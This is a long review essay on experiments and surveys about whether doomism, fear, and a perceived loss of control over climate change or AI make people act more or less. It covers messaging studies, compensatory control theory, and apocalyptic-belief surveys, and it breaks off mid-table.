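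None of the four outcomes is much like joining a campaign. Sharing a fact takes a second, and supporting a policy on a questionnaire takes no effort. The tree task takes effort, but people do it alone and get a guaranteed result, one tree per page. Response efficacy is therefore about as high as it can be for planting a tree, but close to zero for stopping climate change by planting it. We don't know whether participants were thinking about the tree or about climate change when they stopped.

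### Does climate doomism stop people from acting?

Climate doomism is the belief that it is too late to address climate change and that apocalyptic breakdown is inevitable. *I have no future* (2025), a commentary in *Environmental Sociology*, argues that science does not support this belief and that it is dangerous because the despair it causes undermines action and harms mental health. Critics of fatalism about AI make a similar argument, though they have no comparable body of science to cite.

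The tree-planting result does not prove the commentary right, because the gloomy message in the 63-country experiment was not doomist. It described terrible consequences, which a reader could take as a reason to act quickly. An experimenter testing doomism would have to keep the consequences the same and vary whether participants are told that people can still prevent them.

The claim about despair is the weakest part of the argument, because in Bird's research the supporters of climate action who felt more despair also intended to do more. How strongly they agreed that nothing will change, a belief closer to doomism, was almost unrelated to what they intended to do.

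Critics of doomism can make a better argument from the research on fear than from the research on despair. Fear moves people to act much more when they think a remedy works, and doomists, who believe it is too late, think none does. On that reasoning, a doomist will do less than someone equally frightened who thinks the problem is solvable. But he may do no less than someone who has never worried about the climate, since that person has no reason to act either. Whether doomism reduces action overall therefore depends on who becomes a doomist. The movement loses the work of those who used to be hopeful campaigners, but it loses very little from those who used to be indifferent.

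*I have no future* recommends four messages against doomism: that it misunderstands the science, that people can still save a great deal by limiting warming, that support for climate action is wider than most people think, and that the crisis could lead to a fairer society. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested something close to the message about wide support, and it had no effect on belief, policy support or sharing. It reduced tree planting in the unadjusted analysis but increased it once they adjusted for time. Their message about effective collective action strengthened belief among people who were unsure about climate change and raised policy support among those with modest to high belief. Showing that collective action has worked may therefore be more useful than showing that many people agree, although Dono and colleagues' article about successful protests did not clearly make readers more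 willing to protest.

Confident predictions about such messages deserve some suspicion. In a linked experiment, neither academics nor members of the public predicted the eleven interventions' effects on tree planting better than a simple rule such as assuming no effect. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which reports a later tournament of the same kind, found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although large environmental organisations promote the method.

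### Turning to God or government

People who feel powerless may also start to rely on someone else. In 2008, Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed that people with little control over their own lives make up for it by believing more strongly in an outside power that keeps the world in order, such as God or the government. If this compensatory control theory is right, news that humanity has lost control of its future might make people more religious or more trusting of the authorities. They would feel calmer but might see less need to act.

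To test the theory, Kay and colleagues asked people to describe a pleasant recent event that they had controlled either completely or not at all. Those who recalled an event they had not controlled then expressed stronger belief in a God who controls what happens, but not in God as a creator, which suggests that they wanted order in particular and not just comfort. However, each group had only about nine people. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) estimates that so small an experiment would have a 12% to 17% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

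Many experiments followed, on topics ranging from horoscopes and conspiracy theories to the power of rituals. A 2015 meta-analysis of 55 studies by Mark Landau and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24 between losing control and looking for some kind of structure. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder later found a probable coding error in the analysis and, after allowing for unpublished studies, lowered the estimate to 0.19. They also ran seven experiments and found no support for the usual ways of manipulating control.

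Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, then repeated the God experiment with 438 people in the Netherlands and 391 in the United States. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Dutch participants who recalled an event they had not controlled averaged 2.55, compared with 2.76 for those who recalled one they had controlled. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20. These differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and the Dutch difference is in the opposite direction to the one predicted. After adjusting for how religious participants were, the Dutch data were about 5 times more likely, and the American data 11 times more likely, if the task had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

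This is strong evidence against the experiment but weaker evidence against the theory, because the task did not make people feel less in control of their lives. Participants followed the instructions and rated the uncontrolled events as far less controllable. But these were events like a neighbour quietly paying for dinner, which few people would find threatening. If the theory is that people turn to God when they feel powerless, an experiment that didn't make them feel powerless can't refute it.

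Without the manipulation, Americans who felt less control over their lives did believe more strongly in a controlling God, though the correlation was small (−0.14). There was no such relationship in the Netherlands, where Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest people may rely on science or their government instead. The American correlation doesn't show that feeling less control strengthens belief in a controlling God, because believing that God directs events could itself make people feel less in control.

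Hoogeveen and colleagues reused a question from the 2008 experiment that asked how feasible it is that "God, or some type of nonhuman entity, is in control" of events, at least in part. The wording is broad enough that someone who thought extraterrestrials run the world could have given the top score. The replication is therefore also a small, unintended test of whether feeling a loss of control makes people readier to believe in non-human rulers, and it provides no evidence that it does.

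Evidence on the other half of the theory, about government, is harder to judge. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the 2008 research, by Hoogeveen and colleagues. They tested belief in God but not support for government, so the entry includes no replication of the government findings.

People may also react to a loss of control by wanting it back. In an online experiment with 246 people, *Control Deprivation Decreases, Not Increases, Belief in a Controlling God* (2019) found that depriving people of control weakened belief in such a God among those who see themselves as highly independent. It suggests this is because such people are uncomfortable relying on an outside power and would rather restore their own. Bandura similarly predicted that confident people will protest against an unresponsive world. If this pattern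 holds for AI, the same warning might lead one person to trust the government to handle superintelligent machines and another to join a campaign.

According to *When and Why Does Belief In a Controlling God Strengthen Goal Commitment?* (2018), the belief that God controls one's life can strengthen motivation, weaken it or leave it unchanged. People who thought God's interventions followed an understandable logic became more committed to saving money, doing well in their studies and improving their health, plausibly because they could plan around a predictable God. If so, believing that a superintelligent machine nobody could understand was in control might be worse for motivation than believing in an equally powerful God with familiar rules. This is a guess, however, and saving money is a personal goal that people can reach without controlling humanity's future.

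### Robots and the appeal of hierarchy

*As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three newer experiments in which Liying Xu, Feng Yu and colleagues in China applied the theory to robots. They expected people who felt threatened by robots to want a stricter social hierarchy, because a society with fixed ranks is easier to predict.

In the first experiment, 270 people read an article headed either "Robots: Replacing Human Labor?" or "Robots: Just a Fad?". Those who read about robots taking jobs reported less control over their lives, whereas the memory task in the God experiment had not lowered people's sense of control. People who reported less control also had a stronger preference for hierarchy, but this was only a correlation.

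To test whether control was the cause, Xu and colleagues gave 400 people the same articles, then asked half of them to write about a time when they had been firmly in control and the other half to write about an ordinary routine. The robot article increased the preference for hierarchy among people who wrote about a routine, but not among those who wrote about being in control.

The third experiment, with 458 people, replaced the articles with videos. Some participants saw robots skilfully moving boxes, opening doors and holding conversations, while others saw robots struggling with the same tasks. Everyone then read an essay that described society either as orderly, with good laws for dealing with AI, or as disordered and unprepared. The skilful robots made people favour hierarchy more if they had read about a disordered society, but had no significant effect if they had read about an orderly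 one.

These results fit compensatory control theory well, and they suggest that a person might react to a loss of control by wanting someone to be firmly in charge, rather than with despair or activism. In a debate about AI, that person might support a strong regulator, or might equally support handing decisions to a powerful company or machine. Xu and colleagues measured attitudes to rank, not to any of these options, so they could not tell which one people would favour.

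Dolan reports the direction of the effects but not their size. The second experiment asked people to recall a time when they were in control, a method that had no detectable effect on sense of control in Hoogeveen and colleagues' much larger groups. Perhaps it works better on people who have just read something threatening, but someone should repeat the experiment before we rely on its result. Yu also points out that participants may have confused robots with AI, and that Chinese culture is relatively accepting of hierarchy, so people elsewhere might react differently.

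The essay about an orderly society with good laws made robots less unsettling, even though it was fictional. Such reassurance is welcome if the laws exist, but a government that only appeared to have AI under control might calm the public just as well, and calm people may be harder for campaigners to recruit. Xu and colleagues did not ask their participants to do anything about robots, so the experiment did not test whether reassurance reduces action.

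### A few minutes against a settled belief

Agreeing with an article for an afternoon is different from holding a belief for years. Suppose a researcher gives Ruth an article arguing that humanity has already lost control to machines. She reads it for five minutes, agrees with every word, answers some questions and goes home. Omar has believed the same thing for three years. He has argued about it with friends, read the objections and perhaps stopped paying into his pension.

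A settled belief, unlike a message read in an experiment, has time to change the rest of a person's life. It can affect which job he takes, whom he spends time with and whether he has children, and each of these affects how much he can or wants to do about the danger. The belief may also lose its emotional force as he gets used to it. A researcher who measures intentions a few minutes after people read an article can't observe either effect. The gloomy climate message might have made people share more that day and avoid the news a month later, or the reverse.

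Experiments randomly assign people to read the gloomy article, so researchers can say that the article caused a change. Outside the laboratory, people who become convinced that humanity has lost control may already have been anxious, well informed or distrustful of governments. An article might have little effect on a typical reader but a large effect on the sort of person who would have sought it out.

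Few experiments tell people that a remedy is useless, though these would be the most relevant here. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that they are rare because researchers consider it unethical to lower people's efficacy. Persuading someone that condoms don't work could cause real harm, and persuading them that humanity is doomed might too. Researchers can correct a false message at the end of the session, but then they can't follow its effects for a year.

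Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by trying to raise people's sense of control instead of lowering it. They could recruit people like Omar, who already think that humanity has lost control, give half of them good evidence that humans can still influence the outcome, and repeat that evidence over several months. They could then record who goes to meetings, gives money or writes to a politician. If the people who regained some belief in human control did more than the others, fatalism had probably been holding them back. It would still be unclear whether someone like Ruth, who is already active and has friends in the campaign, would stop if she lost that belief.

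## Experiments with messages about AI risk

In most experiments, members of the public read a few paragraphs about AI and then answer questions. Researchers usually vary how dangerous AI sounds. In a few experiments they measure whether readers feel in control, but they ask those readers little or nothing about what they would do. Nobody seems to have spent months trying to restore a sense of control in people like Omar.

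### Fear, hope and whether regulation would work

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, apparently in the summer of 2023, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI. All three articles explained that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or they got out of control. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

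The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Its effect would have been larger if readers had found it as credible as the other two. It also increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

Support for regulation followed a different pattern. Participants said whether they wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support, and average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, although the differences between the three were not statistically significant. Readers who were frightened were more in favour of regulation, as were those who thought it would work, and the hopeful article did more to persuade people that it would. The belief that a response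 will work, called response efficacy, also made a large difference in the research on fear and health.

Feeling hopeful is different from believing in a remedy, however, and readers who felt more hopeful were less in favour of a pause, perhaps because they saw less need for one. Good news about carbon emissions had a similar effect on Hornsey and Fielding's participants. A campaigner for a pause would therefore want readers to believe that a pause would work without thinking that the problem is already being solved.

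Both the frightening and the hopeful articles slightly increased people's intentions to read more about AI risk and to talk about it in the next six months. So a warning of catastrophe did not make readers avoid the subject, but none of the articles told them it was too late.

Roniger asks readers to treat the results with caution. She writes that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing the right statistical analyses. The study also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. An agency modelled on an existing one is also much easier to believe in than a way of taking control back from a superintelligent machine.

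In a separate experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI harm, such as a deepfake or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Every story increased their concern, but stories about one named victim increased it more than stories about large numbers of victims, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Human extinction may be harder to present this way, because it has no single victim and hasn't happened yet.

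### Higher estimates of the danger

Critics of extinction warnings say they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI's existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

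The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both experiments that measured this. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment found no such drop.

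The headlines didn't make present harms seem less important to readers, at least during the few minutes that the experiments lasted. This matters for despair because Abramson and colleagues expected helplessness to spread when people blame a general cause. If the headlines had made readers feel that everything was pointless, present harms might have seemed less important too. The experimenters also asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on judgements of risk.

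A longer and more personal warning seems to change people's estimates more. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

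The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent disempowerment, rose from 50% to 70%. The survey offered only seven ranges, so the median could move only in large steps. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

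The event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to hear a talk with an alarming title. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to an advocate, who is also an author of the paper. The result is still useful because estimates of the danger rose without any sign of resignation. The share who *strongly* agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority went up from 73% to 85%.

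The wording of the question probably helps explain this. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their answers measured how dangerous they thought AI would be if nobody stepped in. Two people could both answer 90% even if only one of them thought governments could still impede the companies. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers could not show which outcome people had come to expect.

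### Sooner, or too late?

News that AI will arrive soon could motivate people to act because the danger is close, or make them give up because they see no time left. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment with 2,440 American adults. They told some participants that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date.

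UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier dates did not generally increase concern about job losses, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found that date more believable.

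This result is only weak evidence against either expectation, because the dates barely changed people's estimates of when jobs would disappear. Readers who don't believe a deadline have no reason to hurry or to give up. An experiment on lost control could have the same problem, because telling people that machines already run the world may not persuade them.

Political messages about AI can change what people want from the government without making them do anything about it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised policies to protect workers.

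In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that willingness by 3 and 3.5 points respectively. Only the statements that contained good news therefore support the claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people.

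Stated intentions were also a poor guide to action. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Part of that gap may be because the survey company made the researchers put the link at the end. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on what people wanted from the government.

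Another pair of experiments points in the opposite direction. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, told about 1,200 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States either that AI replaces human labour or that it creates jobs. Those who read that it replaces labour trusted democracy less and were less willing to get involved politically in how AI develops. In their survey data from 38 European countries, people who thought AI destroys jobs were also less politically engaged with technology.

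A gloomy message about jobs discouraged people in one project, while a cheerful one discouraged them in the other. The results may differ because the pessimistic politician offered a remedy. Readers told only that machines are replacing workers may conclude that politics can't change this, but a politician's promise of protection gives them something to support. The projects also measured different outcomes, and signing a petition takes less effort than becoming politically involved.

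The University of Vienna reports that Granulo and colleagues did not test why their message discouraged people. They propose telling the public that the course of AI is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. This advice is good if people lost interest because they felt powerless, but the researchers did not measure powerlessness or test the reassuring message. They also had no neutral message for comparison, so we can't tell whether the gloomy description discouraged people or the cheerful one encouraged them.

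### Feeling that control is slipping away

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, came closer to measuring the belief that humanity has lost control. They showed 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it and brought clear benefits. Some descriptions also included a paragraph saying that the government could become too dependent on AI to go back, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

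After each description, participants rated two statements. One was that "we are losing control over the important decisions of government", and the other was that anonymous forces beyond their control make the decisions that affect their lives. The table shows the average of the two ratings, where 7 is the strongest feeling of lost control.

| Who does the work, in Wuttke and colleagues | Felt loss of control (1 to 7) |
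|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI, with benefits | 4.50 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to understand | 5.43 |
| AI, with benefits but hard to give up | 5.43 |

People felt less in control even when they read only about benefits. When they also read about dependence on AI, 81.6% scored above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human officials. These are large changes for a paragraph of text, especially since the memory task in the experiments on belief in God had not made people feel less in control of their lives.

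According to compensatory control theory, people who feel powerless turn to an outside power that seems able to keep order. If they turn to the government, trust in it should rise as felt control falls. Trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when people read only about benefits, though better public services are a simpler explanation. In the three versions with a drawback, where people felt least in control, trust fell below the level for human officials. But a government that has made itself dependent on machines is a poor candidate for keeping order, and people might still have turned to God or another authority.

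Readers did not seem resigned either. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI. As with Roniger's questions about regulation, there was an obvious remedy, because a government can usually stop using a computer system it has adopted. But Wuttke and colleagues asked only what people wanted, not whether they would act to get it. The drawbacks are also in themselves reasons to object to AI, so someone might want less of it without feeling powerless.

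People can feel that their country is losing control without feeling that AI controls *them*. In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people whether AI made them feel powerless and whether it made important areas of their lives uncontrollable. Both answers averaged about 2 out of 7. The British scores came from different people answering different questions, so the gap proves little, but it fits Mirels's finding that people's beliefs about their own lives and about politics form separate groups.

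Zhao and colleagues mainly studied conspiracy theories, including the belief that AI secretly gathers information to control humanity. In later experiments, people believed such theories more strongly after reading about a shopping or banking system that acted more independently of humans. Feeling powerless seemed to explain little of this effect. In the first survey, people who thought AI was more autonomous tended to believe the theories more, partly, it seems, because they saw AI as a threat to society. So people might come to believe that machines are secretly in charge because they fear them, without first feeling that they have lost control of their own lives.

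Confidence in a group may change how a message works. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement indirectly increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness. The messages worked more through hope when people thought scientists could work together effectively, and more through favourable beliefs about AI when people thought they could not. If warnings work the same way, a hopeful appeal would suit Ruth better than Omar. But these messages were about useful AI, and believing that scientists can cooperate differs from believing in one's own group.

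### When a machine has already predicted the choice

People might also feel that their choices are settled because a machine can foresee them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studied this in four experiments with 1,305 people. The experiments adapted Newcomb's paradox, a decision theory puzzle in which a predictor has already acted on its forecast of what you will do.

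Participants could take two boxes or only one of them. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that the participant would take both. Participants knew that their choice could no longer change what was in Box B.

| Choice | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both | $4 | $1 |

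Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever the AI predicted. But 41% of people in the first experiment took only Box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided its contents. In the second experiment, 42% to 45% took only Box B with an AI predictor, and about 15% did without one. Across both experiments, the odds of giving up the certain dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI predictor as without one. The predictor was not real, so the effect came entirely from people's beliefs about AI.

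Naito and Shirado conclude that people who see AI as an authority on their behaviour may consider fewer futures. But the participants who took only Box B, leaving the dollar in the other box, acted as if their choice was still evidence of what Box B contained. A fatalist, who thinks Box B will contain the same amount whatever she does, should take both boxes.

This reasoning is defensible if the predictor is accurate enough. Let *a* be how accurate a participant thinks the AI is. If she treats her own choice as evidence of what it predicted, she expects 3*a* dollars from taking only Box B, and *a* + 4(1 − *a*) dollars from taking both. Taking only Box B looks better when *a* is above two-thirds. Participants' average estimate in the second experiment was about 62%, and at that estimate even this reasoning favours taking both boxes. Some participants presumably gave higher estimates, but those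 who took one box and those who took two rated the AI's accuracy similarly.

The effect may not be specific to AI, either. In imaginary situations such as a job interview, participants gave up the certain benefit in 26.7% of choices if an AI had made a prediction, and in 36.6% if a human expert had. People's views on free will did not predict their choices. The experiments are good evidence that some people defer to a confident predictor, but only weak evidence about people who think their choices make no difference.

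In the last experiment, some people played five rounds in which the AI always predicted they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. They saw the result after each round, but 30.6% still took only Box B in the fifth. So for some people, a prediction may keep its influence despite repeated evidence that it is wrong, which is a more worrying result for anyone who constantly hears forecasts of doom.

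### Extinction against jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is a poor choice of topic for campaigners. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and lose interest in dangers unrelated to their own experience. Jobs and children are part of that experience, so a campaign about them could build public demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

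In one experiment, 1,063 Americans saw 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

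The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations and set out to mobilise the public, so their research is not a neutral test. But their affiliations don't obviously favour this result. People who campaign against catastrophic risks would presumably be pleased to find that the public responds to warnings about them, and the authors acknowledge that their conclusion will surprise many in AI safety, who were themselves moved by such warnings.

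The method is a more serious weakness. A forced choice shows which message people prefer, but even the least preferred message might persuade more people to act than no message at all. The method also relies on people knowing what would move them, and the failed predictions about tree planting give some reason to doubt that they do.

Another objection is that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, reached a huge audience and affected public opinion, as Trippenbach and colleagues accept. They answer that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but it implies that extinction warnings could work if people had a real AI disaster to compare them with.

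A larger British trial had similar results for extinction but less similar results for jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the trial, which Social Change Lab, a group that researches social movements, ran in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation when asked. Social Change Lab also planned an American study in a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, but there are no corresponding American results.

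The entrepreneur concludes that the harms that move people tend to be specific, local, immediate and "fightable". Extinction differs from a noisy data centre in all four ways. Residents can object to a planning application and sometimes win, so low response efficacy could explain part of extinction's poor score, but so could distance, disbelief or dislike of thinking about death. If the problem is efficacy, campaigners could keep talking about extinction and explain better what would prevent it. That won't help much if people don't believe the warning.

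### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the belief that humanity has already lost control while keeping the perceived danger the same. The frightening articles mostly changed how dangerous AI seemed. The paragraphs about AI in government made people feel less in control, but also gave them new reasons to dislike it.

People already use a similar belief to argue against action. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes how Senator Richard Blumenthal reasoned that because AI is inevitable, pausing it is unfeasible. We can't tell from a transcript whether believing AI inevitable led him to oppose a pause, or whether he called it inevitable because he already opposed one. An experiment could show which view leads to the other, at least among ordinary readers.

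The main obstacle to these experiments is that a danger sounds smaller once people hear that someone could prevent it. Researchers could avoid this by giving two groups the same explicit probabilities. Both groups would read that AI has a 50% chance of causing human extinction and that governments are as likely as not to sign a treaty. One group would also read that the treaty would make a large difference, and the other that AI is already beyond anyone's control, so a treaty would change nothing.

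| What the group reads | Risk with a treaty | Risk without a treaty | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans still have control | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Humans have lost control | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The overall risk is the same for both groups because 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 50%. Only the second group reads that the outcome is equally likely whatever people do, which is how Seligman and Maier defined having no control. A third group could read the 50% figure and nothing about control, so that the researchers could tell whether hope had encouraged people or hopelessness had discouraged them.

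Readers might not accept the numbers, so the researchers would have to ask them afterwards how likely they thought extinction was and, separately, how much control they thought humans had. The researchers would also need to record actions as well as intentions, because few of Battiston and colleagues' participants signed the petitions they said they would sign. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signatures from 3% to 4%, they would need about 5,300 people in each group, compared with about 400 to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in stated intentions.

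## Surveys of people who expect catastrophe or the end of the world

Many people already expect the end of the world, so researchers don't always have to persuade them that it is coming. In a 2010 Pew poll, which Torres (2017) cites in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 41% of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Surveys can cover beliefs that people have held for years, unlike an experiment in which participants read a five-minute article, but they rarely show what causes what.

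It is also hard to know whether people mean what they say. In May 2012 an Ipsos poll found that one in seven people around the world thought the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) argues that they didn't really believe it, since few seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans that they would never have to repay. But someone who thinks the world will probably end in December still has good reason to make sure they can pay the mortgage in January. A stronger reason for doubt is that people lose nothing by giving a pollster an answer they don't believe, so some may just be expressing a gloomy mood.

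### Who ends the world, and when

Someone waiting for Christ's return and someone expecting a nuclear war may both say that the end is near, but they probably want different things done about it. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, therefore measured five beliefs about the end. They developed a 25-item questionnaire, the End of World Beliefs Scale, in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. After preregistering their hypotheses and analysis plan, they gave it to 1,409 American adults, who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. According to Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

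Each participant read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. The geopolitical risks included nuclear war, and the technological ones included unregulated AI. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they were willing to tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions against it: devoting 10% of American GDP to the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

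The study randomly assigned which risk each person rated but didn't manipulate beliefs about the end of the world, so it was a survey of those beliefs, not an experiment on them. The table combines accounts from UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026), and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

| Belief about the end of the world | What people who held it more strongly tended to do |
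|---|---|
| It is near | See the risk as more severe, and support extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | See the risk as more severe, and support extreme action more |
| God or another supernatural force will cause it | Support extreme action less |
| I have some influence over it | Tolerate more risk, and support extreme action more |
| It will be a good thing | Tolerate more risk, and support extreme action more |

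The first result is that people in this survey who thought the end was near wanted more done. This fits poorly with Growiec and Prettner's argument, which would imply that expecting the end makes people give up.

Belief in a divine cause was the only one of the five associated with less support for action, and it most clearly implies that someone else controls the outcome. That fits the idea that people do less when they think they aren't in control. But a believer might oppose martial law because she thinks nobody *should* interfere with God's plan, or because she trusts God to look after her, as compensatory control theory would suggest. Neither reason would apply to someone who thought a hostile machine was in control.

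The result for personal influence comes closest to testing the effect of perceived control. People who felt they had some influence over the end of the world were more willing to accept drastic government measures, as theories of efficacy predict. They were also more willing to live with the risk, which fits Lazarus and Folkman's point that a threat seems smaller once people think of a remedy. A sense of control could therefore make people calmer about a danger as well as more willing to act against it.

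However, none of the five beliefs is about humanity's control over its future. Omar would probably agree that humans will cause the end, because people are building the machines, but disagree that he has any influence over it. The first answer predicts more support for extreme action, and the second predicts less. People can cause something they can't then stop, so a scale measuring beliefs about who causes the end doesn't separate those who think humans can still prevent it from those who think they can't.

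StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end of the world accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. These beliefs were among the strongest predictors in the analysis, which also included political orientation and personal experience of the risk. But all the outcomes were opinions, and someone can approve of spending a tenth of American GDP, or about $3 trillion a year, without campaigning for it.

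### Welcoming the end and still fighting it

Billet and colleagues found that people who thought the end of the world would be good gave more support to extreme action against global risks. This puzzled the researchers, since people who welcome the end seem to have little reason to prevent it. They checked whether religious fundamentalism or a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories explained the result, and neither did.

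Their greater tolerance of risk is easier to understand. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see the end more positively than other participants, as a necessary step towards something better. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that people who expect a utopia afterwards, and think they have a role in bringing it about, can tolerate threats that distress others.

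Experiments by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* partly support this pattern. In the first two, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant to an article predicting the end of humanity. In the other three, the researchers prompted some participants to think about symbolic immortality, or living on through things like one's children, work or country. Believers in the soul then resisted the prediction more. These experiments were small, with PsyPost reporting 80 participants in one and 144 in another. Still, the results suggest that people who expect to survive death may mind the end of humanity once they think about what they would leave behind, much as Scheffler would expect.

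One possible explanation for the support for extreme action is that not all three actions were ways of preventing a catastrophe. Overthrowing the government and the whole social order would itself be a kind of catastrophe, and someone who hopes for a better world after this one collapses might favour it whatever the risk. If this is right, people who welcome the end should be more likely than others to support revolution, but no more likely to support spending 10% of GDP. Combining the three actions into one score would hide that difference.

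Another possible explanation is that some respondents agree with most statements, so they appear both to welcome the end and to support drastic measures. This can't be the whole explanation, because those respondents would also tend to agree that God will cause the end, and belief in a divine cause was associated with less support for action.

### Looking after one's own

Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). They ran the survey in January and February 2013, a few weeks after the date of the predicted Mayan apocalypse had passed. On average, respondents put the chance that humans would be wiped out within 100 years at about 25%, and 24% put it at 50% or more.

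The survey also included six statements about how to respond to the world's future, two for each of three attitudes Eckersley had described earlier: nihilism, a loss of belief in any social or moral order; fundamentalism, a retreat into certainty; and activism, an attempt to transform society. The table shows how many people agreed with each statement, grouped by how likely they thought extinction was.

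| Statement in Randle and Eckersley (shortened) | Extinction less than 50% likely (1,571 people) | Extinction 50% likely or more (502 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we have to look after ourselves and those we love (nihilism) | 44% | 60% |
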